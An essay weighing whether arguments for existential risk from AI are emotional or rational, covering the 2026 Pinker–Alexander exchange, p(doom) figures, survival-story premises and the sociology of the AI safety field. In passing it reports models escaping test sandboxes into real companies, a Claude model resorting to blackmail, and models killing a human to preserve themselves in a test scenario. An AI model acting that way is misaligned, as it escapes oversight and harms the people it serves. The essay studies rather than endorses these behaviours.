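# Are arguments for existential risk from AI emotional or rational, and how should claims of distant catastrophe be judged?

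## What the risk argument says and what it means to call it emotional

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. For more than a decade, some philosophers and computer scientists have held that artificial intelligence poses one. They argue that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it may well destroy or permanently disempower humanity. This report calls that claim the risk argument. Defenders think it deserves belief or action. Critics reject the argument or the way people make it, and they often complain that it is emotional, meaning that fear and storytelling have taken the place of evidence. The dispute is partly about AI and partly about how to judge any claim about a catastrophe that has never happened and may be far off.

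The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them), replied on 8 September. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to a BBC report carried in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), Hubinger called the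 risk from existing models low. He was worried about later systems that improve themselves, but did not explain how they would kill everyone.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a communications blunder or fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

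On 20 September Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, challenged the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had done enough calling people like him paranoid. Pinker had doubted AI doom scenarios in print since 2018, and in a statement that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he described the case for them as a chain of dubious assumptions. He declined the challenge on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), writing that debates with an audience vote reward zingers and that their results depend on who turns up. He stood by the word "preposterous" for most of the scenarios but insisted that an attack on an idea is not an attack on a person, and he set out four arguments for Alexander to answer.

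Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, addressed those arguments in order on 6 October. He granted that stage debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable. Pinker (2026) replied on 23 November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It opens with a passage from "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker also noted that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. He called such figures "moods with decimal points", a phrase quoted by Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the exchange. Robbins also observed that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, so they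 disagree about less than their tone suggests.

### The argument in two premises

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, states the risk argument carefully in two premises. The first is that AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful. The second is that if AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Together these imply that AI systems will destroy humanity, so anyone who expects humanity to survive has to deny at least one of them. Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible denials into four "survival stories" and identify a difficulty for each.

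| Survival story | What saves humanity | Premise it denies | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | One | Recent progress, and the money and talent behind it, point the other way |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful | One | The whole world would have to agree, though each party gains by carrying on |
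| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Two | Resources are scarce and humans plan to control AI, so goals are likely to conflict |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity | Two | More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and reliability has limits |

Any one of the four safeguards can prevent destruction, so the chance of destruction is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on through all four. If each had an even chance of failing even after the earlier ones had failed, the chance of destruction would be one in sixteen, or about 6%. A person can therefore reach a figure not far from Hubinger's while thinking that each safeguard is as likely to work as not. But if the same haste causes both alignment and oversight to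 fail, multiplying their separate chances of failure, rather than using the chance that one fails given that the other has, understates the danger.

As worded, premise two is stronger than most defenders need. Hubinger's estimate of somewhat above 10% leaves most of the probability with the survival stories, so he did not claim that powerful AI *will* destroy humanity. The version in dispute is that both premises are likely enough to matter, and a critic cannot refute it just by showing that destruction is not inevitable. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that ruling out any significant risk would require unreasonable confidence in the survival stories.

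This is the most contestable step in their paper, and they acknowledge that it moves the burden of proof onto the sceptic. Most writing on the subject lists the steps to destruction, and readers then call each step speculative. They can make the same complaint about a list of ways to survive. But the number of items on either list depends partly on how one groups the possibilities. "Technical plateau", for example, is a single row in the table but covers every way in which AI might fail to become powerful enough to threaten humanity.

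Technical plateau has also become less plausible since they wrote. They recorded doubts about whether larger language models would ever learn to plan, and about whether the supply of human-written training data would last. By October 2026 Alexander could cite an unreleased OpenAI model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Solving mathematics problems is still some way from having power over the world. But premise one does not strictly require superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which millions of AIs of roughly human ability run much of the economy and its weapons. That future would still be possible even if Pinker is right that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit.

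They define failure to survive as extinction, a population collapse lasting thousands of years, or people losing the ability to make meaningful choices about their own lives. AI systems merely holding political control would not count. Their time frame is a few thousand years, whereas Hubinger was talking about the death of every human within ten years, so somebody could consistently assign a 10% probability to Hubinger's claim and a much higher one to theirs.

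### Belief as a number

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes something. A passenger's chance of dying in a plane crash, by contrast, is a frequency calculated from more than a century of flights and accidents. Nobody has a comparable record of societies that built superintelligence.

Bets help explain what a subjective probability means. A person who gives an event a 10% chance should be indifferent between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if they draw the one red ball from a bag of ten. This test works well enough for elections and rain but badly for extinction, because no one would be left to collect the prize. Extinction estimates therefore lack one of the usual checks on whether people believe the numbers they give.

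People in the AI industry call such a number p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists values from "above zero" for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to above 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some arises because people are answering different questions. Shendruk gives Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a p(doom) of 10–25%, but the 25% that Axios reports from him was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Shendruk also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half. Two people's figures are hard to compare without a date and a definition of doom.

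Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing this year, and a failure would kill 5,000 people in the town below. The expected loss is 0.01 × 5,000 + 0.99 × 0, or 50 lives. The town can afford to make the dam safe or to rebuild a road junction where 20 people will otherwise certainly die this year, but not both. Repairing the dam has the higher expected value, at 50 lives saved against 20, even though there is a 99% chance that the repair will save nobody.

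Someone who judges AI risk by expected loss can think catastrophe unlikely and still want to make preventing it the top priority. But the conclusion then depends on the probability, which is not based on counted cases. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, changing that probability by a tenth of a percentage point changes the expected loss by millions of lives.

### Four different charges

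People who call the risk argument emotional may mean any of four things: that fear caused the belief, that the argument persuades by stirring feeling, that people's stated probabilities reflect their moods, or that its defenders demand a response out of proportion to the odds. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

The charge about causes is a claim about the believers' lives and characters. According to Alexander, Pinker had said, or helped others to say, that people fear AI because they are male, live unconventional lives or are paranoid; Pinker denied that this was his main contribution. Testing such a claim would mean asking when the believers came to their view, what they stood to gain from it, whether they revised it when the facts changed, and whether people of quite different temperaments reached it separately. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*,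 Alexander (2026) uses this kind of evidence against the related suspicion that commercial interest produced the warnings. He notes that the heads of the AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is decent evidence against a commercial motive, but it does little to settle whether the warnings came from fear, since people can be afraid without having anything to sell.

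Evidence of fear would not settle whether the argument is emotional or rational. Coxon wrote that senior people at the laboratories express fear in private, but people who had concluded on good grounds that they might be killed would also be afraid. One would need to know whether the fear or the belief came first. Even a belief that began in fear might be supported by true premises.

Whether the argument persuades by stirring emotion depends on how audiences respond to it. In Fortune (2026), a technology reporter described how Coxon's message reached a group chat of journalists who do not cover AI, one of whom asked what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse". The reporter attributed some of the effect to Coxon's authoritative confidence and Hubinger's quick agreement, and complained that Coxon had not supplied "receipts". One group chat is thin evidence of what moves people, but it is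 relevant. A proper test would give some readers the two premises in plain words and others the same content as a story like "AI 2027", then compare how much each group changed its mind.

A single sentence can also appeal to both feeling and reason. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. The image is frightening, but it is also fair to point out that almost nobody accepts such odds from a plane, a drug or a reactor.

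Pinker's remark about moods and Shendruk's description of p(doom) as "a hunch with a percent sign" are both criticisms of the numbers. One way to test these criticisms is to check whether a person gives roughly the same figure when the question is reworded, and whether their figure for 2030 is no higher than their figure for 2100, as arithmetic requires. Their figure should also change with relevant news but not because they are having a bad day. When the same person gives 10% to events that can be checked, about one in ten of those events should happen. Figures that only expressed a mood would do poorly on most of these tests. Axios offers a milder reading, that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, the figure reflects something about the speaker's state of knowledge, but nobody should treat it as a measurement.

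Whether a response to AI risk is proportionate depends on the size of the possible loss, its probability, how far the response would lower that probability, and the response's own drawbacks, not on anyone's feelings. This test applies both to Coxon's urging that researchers at the laboratories consider speaking up instead of putting their heads down and to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. A critic who dismisses the probability estimates as meaningless expressions of mood cannot also hold that the response exceeds what the odds warrant, unless the critic supplies some odds or a rule for acting without them.

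### Why the claim is hard to judge

Nearly all these tests are hard to apply to the claim because the predicted event has no precedent, its time horizon is long or unknown, and nobody would learn anything from the event itself.

No AI has ever destroyed a civilisation, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate the risk. Shendruk treats this as a decisive difference from weather forecasts and air safety, and adds that if it had happened, we would all be gone. Anyone able to check the record will therefore find no such catastrophe, which makes its absence somewhat less reassuring. The record also covers only years in which no AI was powerful enough to cause one.

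Hubinger gave a time horizon of a decade, while Pinker remarks that Alexander has given odds without dates. Years without a catastrophe can't refute an undated prediction. A dated prediction is also harder to test than it looks. If 10% is exactly the right figure, there is a 90% chance that the catastrophe won't happen within the decade, and its absence would count only slightly against the estimate.

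Flying became safe in large part because investigators examined wreckage and engineers changed the next aircraft. People could not learn from extinction in this way, because no one would survive to investigate it.

Each of these problems is manageable alone. A new drug has no record, but a trial yields one within months or years. The first Moon landing had no precedent either, but its planners knew within days whether they had been right. A large enough asteroid would allow no second attempt, but craters show roughly how often asteroids strike. AI presents all three problems at once, so we have to rely on reasoning about how AI systems work and on evidence from smaller events. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, offered such evidence in the same week as Hubinger. He pointed to models from several developers that had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real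 companies, though no one had asked them to (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). How much such an incident should change someone's mind depends on how surprising it would be if premise two were false. A reader who expects accidents like this from any powerful new software will learn less from it than one who thought the test environments would hold.

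## The case that fear and group loyalty drive the alarm

### Long deductions with nothing to check them

There is no record of AI catastrophes to consult, so defenders have to forecast by reasoning, and Pinker thinks their reasoning is no longer checked against anything that could correct it. In a 2023 email exchange published in Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, he wrote that discussions of the threat are "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, sociology, the history of technology and "real AI", in a passage that Marginal Revolution reprinted. In his view, people start from a couple of assumptions, add one dubious step after another, and end up far from anything in human experience.

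Pinker also gave a social explanation for the alarm. Rationalists try to train themselves out of bias, and effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good. Pinker said parts of both movements had gone from preventing malaria to seeding the galaxy with computers full of uploaded minds. He called this an occupational hazard of a "community" that prides itself on raw brainpower. People who admire cleverness may trust a clever deduction over messy facts that contradict it.

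He wrote that a deduction of this kind "exponentiates our ignorance with each link", and he is right about the arithmetic. If an argument has ten steps that must all hold, someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends with a probability of 35%. Someone who gives each step 50% ends with 0.1%. They differ by less than a factor of two on each step but by a factor of more than 350 on the conclusion. A long chain doesn't necessarily make the conclusion negligible, since ten steps at 80% give 11%, which is close to Hubinger's estimate. The calculation also assumes that there is only one route to disaster, so defenders who see several would put the probability somewhat higher.

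In his 2026 letter, Pinker applies the complaint to the idea of intelligence. Alexander quotes him objecting that doomer scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that can be extrapolated from animals to dull humans to smart humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. On this view, an AI designing a deadly germ would still have to wait for laboratory results, however fast it thought. Pinker's first example of a preposterous scenario was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses human bodies as raw material.

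In his November essay, Pinker observes that Alexander's figures for extinction by AI are higher than a prediction market's odds of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison is jarring, though it compares an event with no date to one with a deadline. Four days later, *Skeptic* magazine released Shermer's podcast episode with Pinker, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), which also raised the question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

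Alexander answered the letter partly by reviewing Pinker's own predictions. In 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome their failures at simple sums, but GPT-4 overcame them. In 2023 he pointed out that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Pinker's grounding in cognitive psychology did not stop him from misjudging AI, but his mistakes were about how capable the systems would become, so they are little evidence of whether capable systems would harm anyone.

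Two days after Hubinger's post, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire made the complaint more bluntly in *Fear Is Not an Argument* (2026), calling the claim that something like ChatGPT might soon kill us all "vague and unfalsifiable". He concedes that it might be true and that people with credentials believe it, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He also brings up the Year-2000 bug. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so some software could read 2000 as 1900, and serious people warned that banks and power stations would fail. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and very little broke.

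The comparison supports Lemire's point about vagueness. In 1999 an engineer could find the faulty line of code, set a test machine's clock forward and see what happened, whereas nobody can point to the part of an AI system that will turn it against people. The bug is a much weaker example of needless alarm, because the quiet New Year is consistent both with repairs having averted a disaster and with the danger having always been small.

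### Parables before evidence

Many critics object to how defenders present the argument for existential risk as much as to its premises. They usually target *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if companies train future AIs by anything like current methods, the AIs will develop preferences very unlike ours and, once they are stronger than humans, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

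For *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) searched the book for evidence. They run Mechanize, a start-up trying to automate work with AI, and they open by noting that their critics say their work will destroy the world. They report that nearly every chapter either begins with an allegory or is itself fiction, and that one of the book's three parts is entirely a story about an invented AI called Sable. The chapter on why AIs would turn out misaligned contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company whose AI is called Mink. They found "effectively zero empirical research" in that chapter to support its claim.

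Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence, but most of what Barnett and colleagues could find was in an online appendix. It includes a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, models that chose to kill a human to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic had invented, and chatbots that drove users into delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are rare, and human rather than alien. A reader of the book reads at length about Mink and Sable before reaching this list. Laboratory work suggests that vivid outcomes push up people's estimates of risk, so the book may raise readers' estimates before they see most of the evidence.

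In an interview for *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* (Samuel, 2025), Soares told the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel that he objected to the word "risk", because nobody in a car speeding towards a cliff says "let's talk about gravity risk, guys". The analogy is persuasive because it assumes that catastrophe lies ahead, which is what the argument has to establish.

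Barnett and colleagues also argue by analogy, so that alone can't be the fault in Yudkowsky and Soares's writing. They describe a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office and might, in theory, be poisoning everyone, to argue that friendly behaviour is good evidence of friendly motives. They compare AI to Microsoft and to genetically enhanced humans to argue that it will gain power gradually. These are reasonable ways to make a point clear. Their complaint is fair where Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story without evidence to support it, and readers have to check for that claim by claim.

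Barnett and colleagues call the book's method "more theology than science", using "theology" for untestable theories about ideal, ultrapowerful beings that don't exist. They say proponents support such theories with long abstract reasoning and allegory, and end with a choice between salvation and ruin that leaves no room for muddling through. Belief in a flat Earth is false, but they wouldn't call it theological because it comes from observation, however badly interpreted. They also warn that outsiders can too easily dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares by calling them religious leaders.

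*The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025) attributes Yudkowsky's position to an obsession with death and a fear of a "techno-deity". *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes the hopeful side of the same tradition, in which futurists such as Ray Kurzweil promised that machines would lengthen life and free the mind from the body. Yudkowsky's history partly fits this reading. Samuel reports that he began by wanting to speed up superintelligence and still thinks it is humanity's only way of settling other solar systems before the sun dies. But he started out hopeful and became afraid after studying the subject, which makes him an awkward example of fear producing a belief. Resemblance to religion is weak evidence in any case, since warnings about nuclear war also involve a threshold, total ruin beyond it and a demand that people change their ways.

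Samuel, who trained in philosophy, makes the subtler criticism that the dispute is between two worldviews. She found much of the book "alarmingly compelling", then read people who expect AI to be a normal technology and found them compelling too. The two views were like the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck, but never both at once. She usually finds it easy to weigh an argument against its counterargument, and her difficulty in this case led her to that conclusion.

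Samuel uses "worldview" to mean a story that combines basic assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence, ways of making predictions, and values. Because these parts fit together, someone looking at the whole can miss a faulty assumption or a value they don't share, and the story seems more plausible than it is. This would explain how a story could persuade a sincere and intelligent person without any panic. The headline is critical only of the doomers, but Samuel makes the same diagnosis of people who think AI is normal. The diagnosis is therefore a reason to examine the parts of both stories separately, not to prefer either one.

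Some evidence also counts against the idea that the alarm spreads by stirring feeling. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complains that the warnings are too flat. Hubinger mentioned human extinction as if it were "a fun little factoid". Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, wrote, with many dry qualifications, that there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Such warnings seem poorly suited to frightening the public. The complaint about parables applies much more to one popular book than to these researchers.

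### How a field could talk itself into alarm

The social version of the charge could be true even if no one is frightened or dishonest. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out most of it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), a critique of extinction forecasts. They start with who enters the field. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who believes that can reasonably think it might change the world for the worse. Similarly, people who already worry about existential risk may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

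A made-up example shows how much self-selection can skew opinion within a field. Suppose 1,000 students read the risk argument with equal care. A hundred of them put the risk at 10% or more, and the other 900 think it negligible. Half of the hundred go into AI safety, along with 2% of the rest. The field then has 68 members, 50 of whom put the risk at 10% or more. That is nearly three in four, compared with one in ten of the original readers, though nobody has changed their mind or exaggerated. An outsider who takes the specialists' agreement as a sign of where careful study leads would wrongly conclude that most careful readers put the risk that high.

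After they join, newcomers keep hearing the belief that brought them in. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the AI safety community as "a bit insular", with an echo chamber that can be deafening. They add that claiming a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to show identity and commitment to the cause. If they are right, a member who privately puts the risk at 5% has a reason to say 15%, and the next newcomer will take the higher figure as evidence.

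In most fields, events would eventually expose a group's shared bias. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a community of election forecasters favoured incumbents, the bias would be obvious after a few elections. Extinction forecasts get no such correction, and the usual ways of scoring forecasters encourage overestimates. One common rule gives an infinite penalty to someone who said an event had zero chance if it then happens, but barely penalises someone who routinely gives one-in-a-million events a 1% chance. A forecaster with only a vague range in mind therefore does best to report the top of it.

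Argument doesn't seem to correct the figures either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants had months to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people's forecasts largely reflect the beliefs they already held.

Some steps in this account have much better support than others. Selection almost certainly occurs, since people rarely devote careers to dangers they think are imaginary. The signalling claim is a guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer no measurements for it. One could test it by comparing members' anonymous risk estimates with their public ones, or by asking people for an estimate before they join and again two years later. Hubinger publicly puts the chance above 10% within a decade, while Samuel attributes a figure of 99.5% to Yudkowsky,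 so any pressure to conform has not produced agreement.

Narayanan and Kapoor also list only pressures that raise estimates of the risk, and omit those that lower them. Researchers who build AI for a living have an obvious reason to think it safe, and people who worry about it face ridicule outside their own circle. When Wennerberg asked at a book talk why people protesting against data centres had so little to do with people who fear extinction, the audience laughed. Selection affects the sceptics too, because people who find the danger absurd after a little reading won't spend years studying it.

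Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed study of the AI safety community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. To learn how social, intellectual and organisational practices create and maintain the community, they analysed four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their work as an ethnography, a study based on close observation of how a group behaves.

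Ahmed and colleagues argue that the overlapping groups around effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. The community's recruitment and research now sustain each other. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who learns almost everything she knows about the danger from people who already believe in it. She joins a campus group out of concern for ethics, reads the book *Superintelligence*, follows online debates into a job building language models, and spends her spare time reading safety papers on the same forums.

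In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to these causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund collapsed when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community survived. Its members now work across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which gives a fairly small group lasting influence on public debate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* highlights the study's points about the group's close networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and risk of becoming a monoculture in which everyone makes the same mistakes.

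This is good evidence that the mechanism could work as Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but weak evidence of how strong it is, because Ahmed and colleagues studied one community in depth and did not examine others closely. Particle physicists also have jargon and depend on reputation. Showing that AI safety is unusually closed would require a similar study of another group, such as AI ethics researchers who focus on present-day harms. The blurb for a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, goes much further and describes the field as a community propped up by its own "spiral of reproduced urgency." Observing forums and prizes can't establish that, since a community facing a real emergency would also keep reminding itself of the urgency.

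The field does differ from others in how much of it developed outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community and left behind academia's drawbacks, and perhaps some of its strengths. One such strength is anonymous review by people who don't share the author's assumptions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a partial substitute, a code that would require researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders could challenge their work.

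### Warnings as a sales pitch

The commercial charge is about motive and, unlike everything above, can hold even if nobody is afraid. An insider who admits that the company's product is dangerous ordinarily gains credibility, because the admission goes against the insider's interests. Critics who make this charge, such as the science writer Philip Ball, deny that it does. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", and in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

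The oldest version of this argument holds that AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* wrote that "The paranoia is the marketing", and quoted the journalist Brian Merchant, who explained that scaring customers is no problem for a company whose service promises fearsome power. A second version holds that the warnings distract from AI's existing harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, noted that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. The most popular version, according to Alexander, is about regulation and holds that if AI is too dangerous for most people to build, governments may leave it to a few large, well-connected companies.

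Alexander replied to all three versions in October 2026 and gave specific evidence that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies. He links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion about strategy between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others, when Amodei didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast interview, Amodei, then an ordinary OpenAI employee, worried about how to get many AI organisations to cooperate on safety.

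Alexander also points to people who have no financial reason to raise the alarm. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun, left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. Several people gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares.

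This refutes the claim that companies invented the danger to make money. Amodei can't have been promoting a product in 2013, and people who want to get rich don't usually start by risking $2 million. Share prices are also evidence against the claim, at least in the short run, since Lennard herself mentions that AI stocks fell in the days after the September warnings. The survey is weaker evidence because people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer questions about it, a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor note in this series of surveys.

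But the reply does not answer a more careful version of the charge. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) grants that the danger may be real and says a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether or not anyone intends it. Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. Sincerity does not refute this charge, because it concerns the warning's effect on investors and customers. But Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt it. He studied more than seventy television adverts for AI, and the uses he mentions are domestic, such as organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If companies thought fear sold their products, they would presumably use it in their adverts.

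A weaker form of the regulatory version could still be true. Someone who has sincerely feared AI since 2013 can still prefer the safety rules that hurt competitors most. Checking this would require examining which rules each company supports and who would bear the cost.

Critics who blame fear and group loyalty can use some of Alexander's own evidence. The 2013 document he cites as evidence that Amodei had no commercial motive also shows that Amodei belonged to a small group of AI safety enthusiasts with Yudkowsky, years before there was much AI to observe. While defending Amodei, Alexander also describes him at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia".

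## The case that the argument must be judged on its premises

Critics say that Amodei was anxious and that spending years among people who feared AI made his fear worse. Defenders answer that even if this is true, it has no bearing on whether AI will become extremely powerful or what it would then do. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of how someone came to believe it. If a man tells a neighbour he hates that her roof is on fire, she can find out whether it is true by looking at the roof, whatever his motives.

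It does matter if she is abroad and he tells her by telephone. She can't look, so she has to ask whether he would say it even if it weren't true. Most people are in her position when they hear about AI. They can't check how far the models will improve or whether anyone will be able to control them, so they rely on people who have studied the question and try to guess what those people are like.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) allows for both situations. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was answering a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed extinction warnings as fearmongering and likened them to a magician's sleight of hand. He wants decision makers to disregard attacks on the character and motives of people who raise an alarm, unless the attack "bears on the credibility of the advice". That exception is large,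 because an adviser's motives often do bear on the credibility of the advice when nearly everybody is relying on it.

Some critics of the risk argument accept most of this. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who thinks extinction scenarios are based more on science fiction than on science, lists several motives for alarm in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch. He has seen people make a mild statement about danger, get attention for it, become more alarmist, and then feel they had to stay consistent with what they had said. But he writes that any one person's motives are hard to guess, and that arguments about substance matter most.

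Two days after Coxon resigned, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI hype, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He also objected to people who were lying about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic or calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus thinks Coxon's time at the two companies, about three years in total, qualifies him to describe what people there think, but that some of his other claims are speculative or outside his expertise. Coxon's honesty therefore matters a good deal when he reports his colleagues' views, but has very little bearing on whether those views are right.

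### When the origin of a belief counts against it

A debunking argument is an argument that whatever produced a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the same reading in January and July, so the reading is no evidence that the room is at 20 degrees, or that it isn't.

How much someone's belief should count as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely they would be to hold it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader gives the risk argument a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9. If she meets a believer who would be four times as likely to accept the argument if it were right as if it were wrong, her odds should rise to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If the believer would have accepted it just as readily either way, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 10%. A successful debunking argument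 therefore removes one reason for belief, but it can't lower her estimate below the original 10%.

The imaginary student in Ahmed and colleagues' study learned about the danger mostly from believers, so her belief is a good candidate for debunking. Those believers would presumably have recommended the same book and forums if the danger were unreal, because there had been no past catastrophe, or escape from one, to correct them. Her belief then adds almost no evidence to theirs, and the beliefs of a thousand students like her would add little more. But anyone can still examine the argument in the book. She may also have read technical results on those forums, such as models breaking out of test environments, that would have been different if the models had always worked as intended. To the extent that she based her view on those results, this reason for debunking it does not apply.

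The belief that AI poses an existential risk is harder to explain away when people come to it from outside or give something up for it. Jacob Tsimerman announced immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. A wish to belong to a worried community is a poor explanation for that decision. He gave up less than it appears, though, since he also said he did not see much future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed.

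On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about existential risk from AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, presented the letter as a response to people who attributed the concern to company hype, and said that mathematicians "can see independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is worrying. Terence Tao published the announcement on his blog and supported the letter, but was not eligible to sign because he had collaborated with the AI industry. Since such collaboration made people ineligible, commercial interest is an unlikely explanation for the signatures.

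Mathematicians can, however, see for themselves how fast AI is getting better at mathematics, which is evidence for premise one. Their work doesn't show them what a powerful system would do to people, and many of them have probably read the same books on premise two as everyone else. The letter also came eight days after Coxon's post, when the subject was widely covered in the news. Their testimony deserves more weight than the student's, but mostly on premise one, which recent progress already supports.

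### Alexander's answer on intelligence

Alexander replies that his argument doesn't depend on treating intelligence as a single quantity, which Pinker objects to. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human intelligence.

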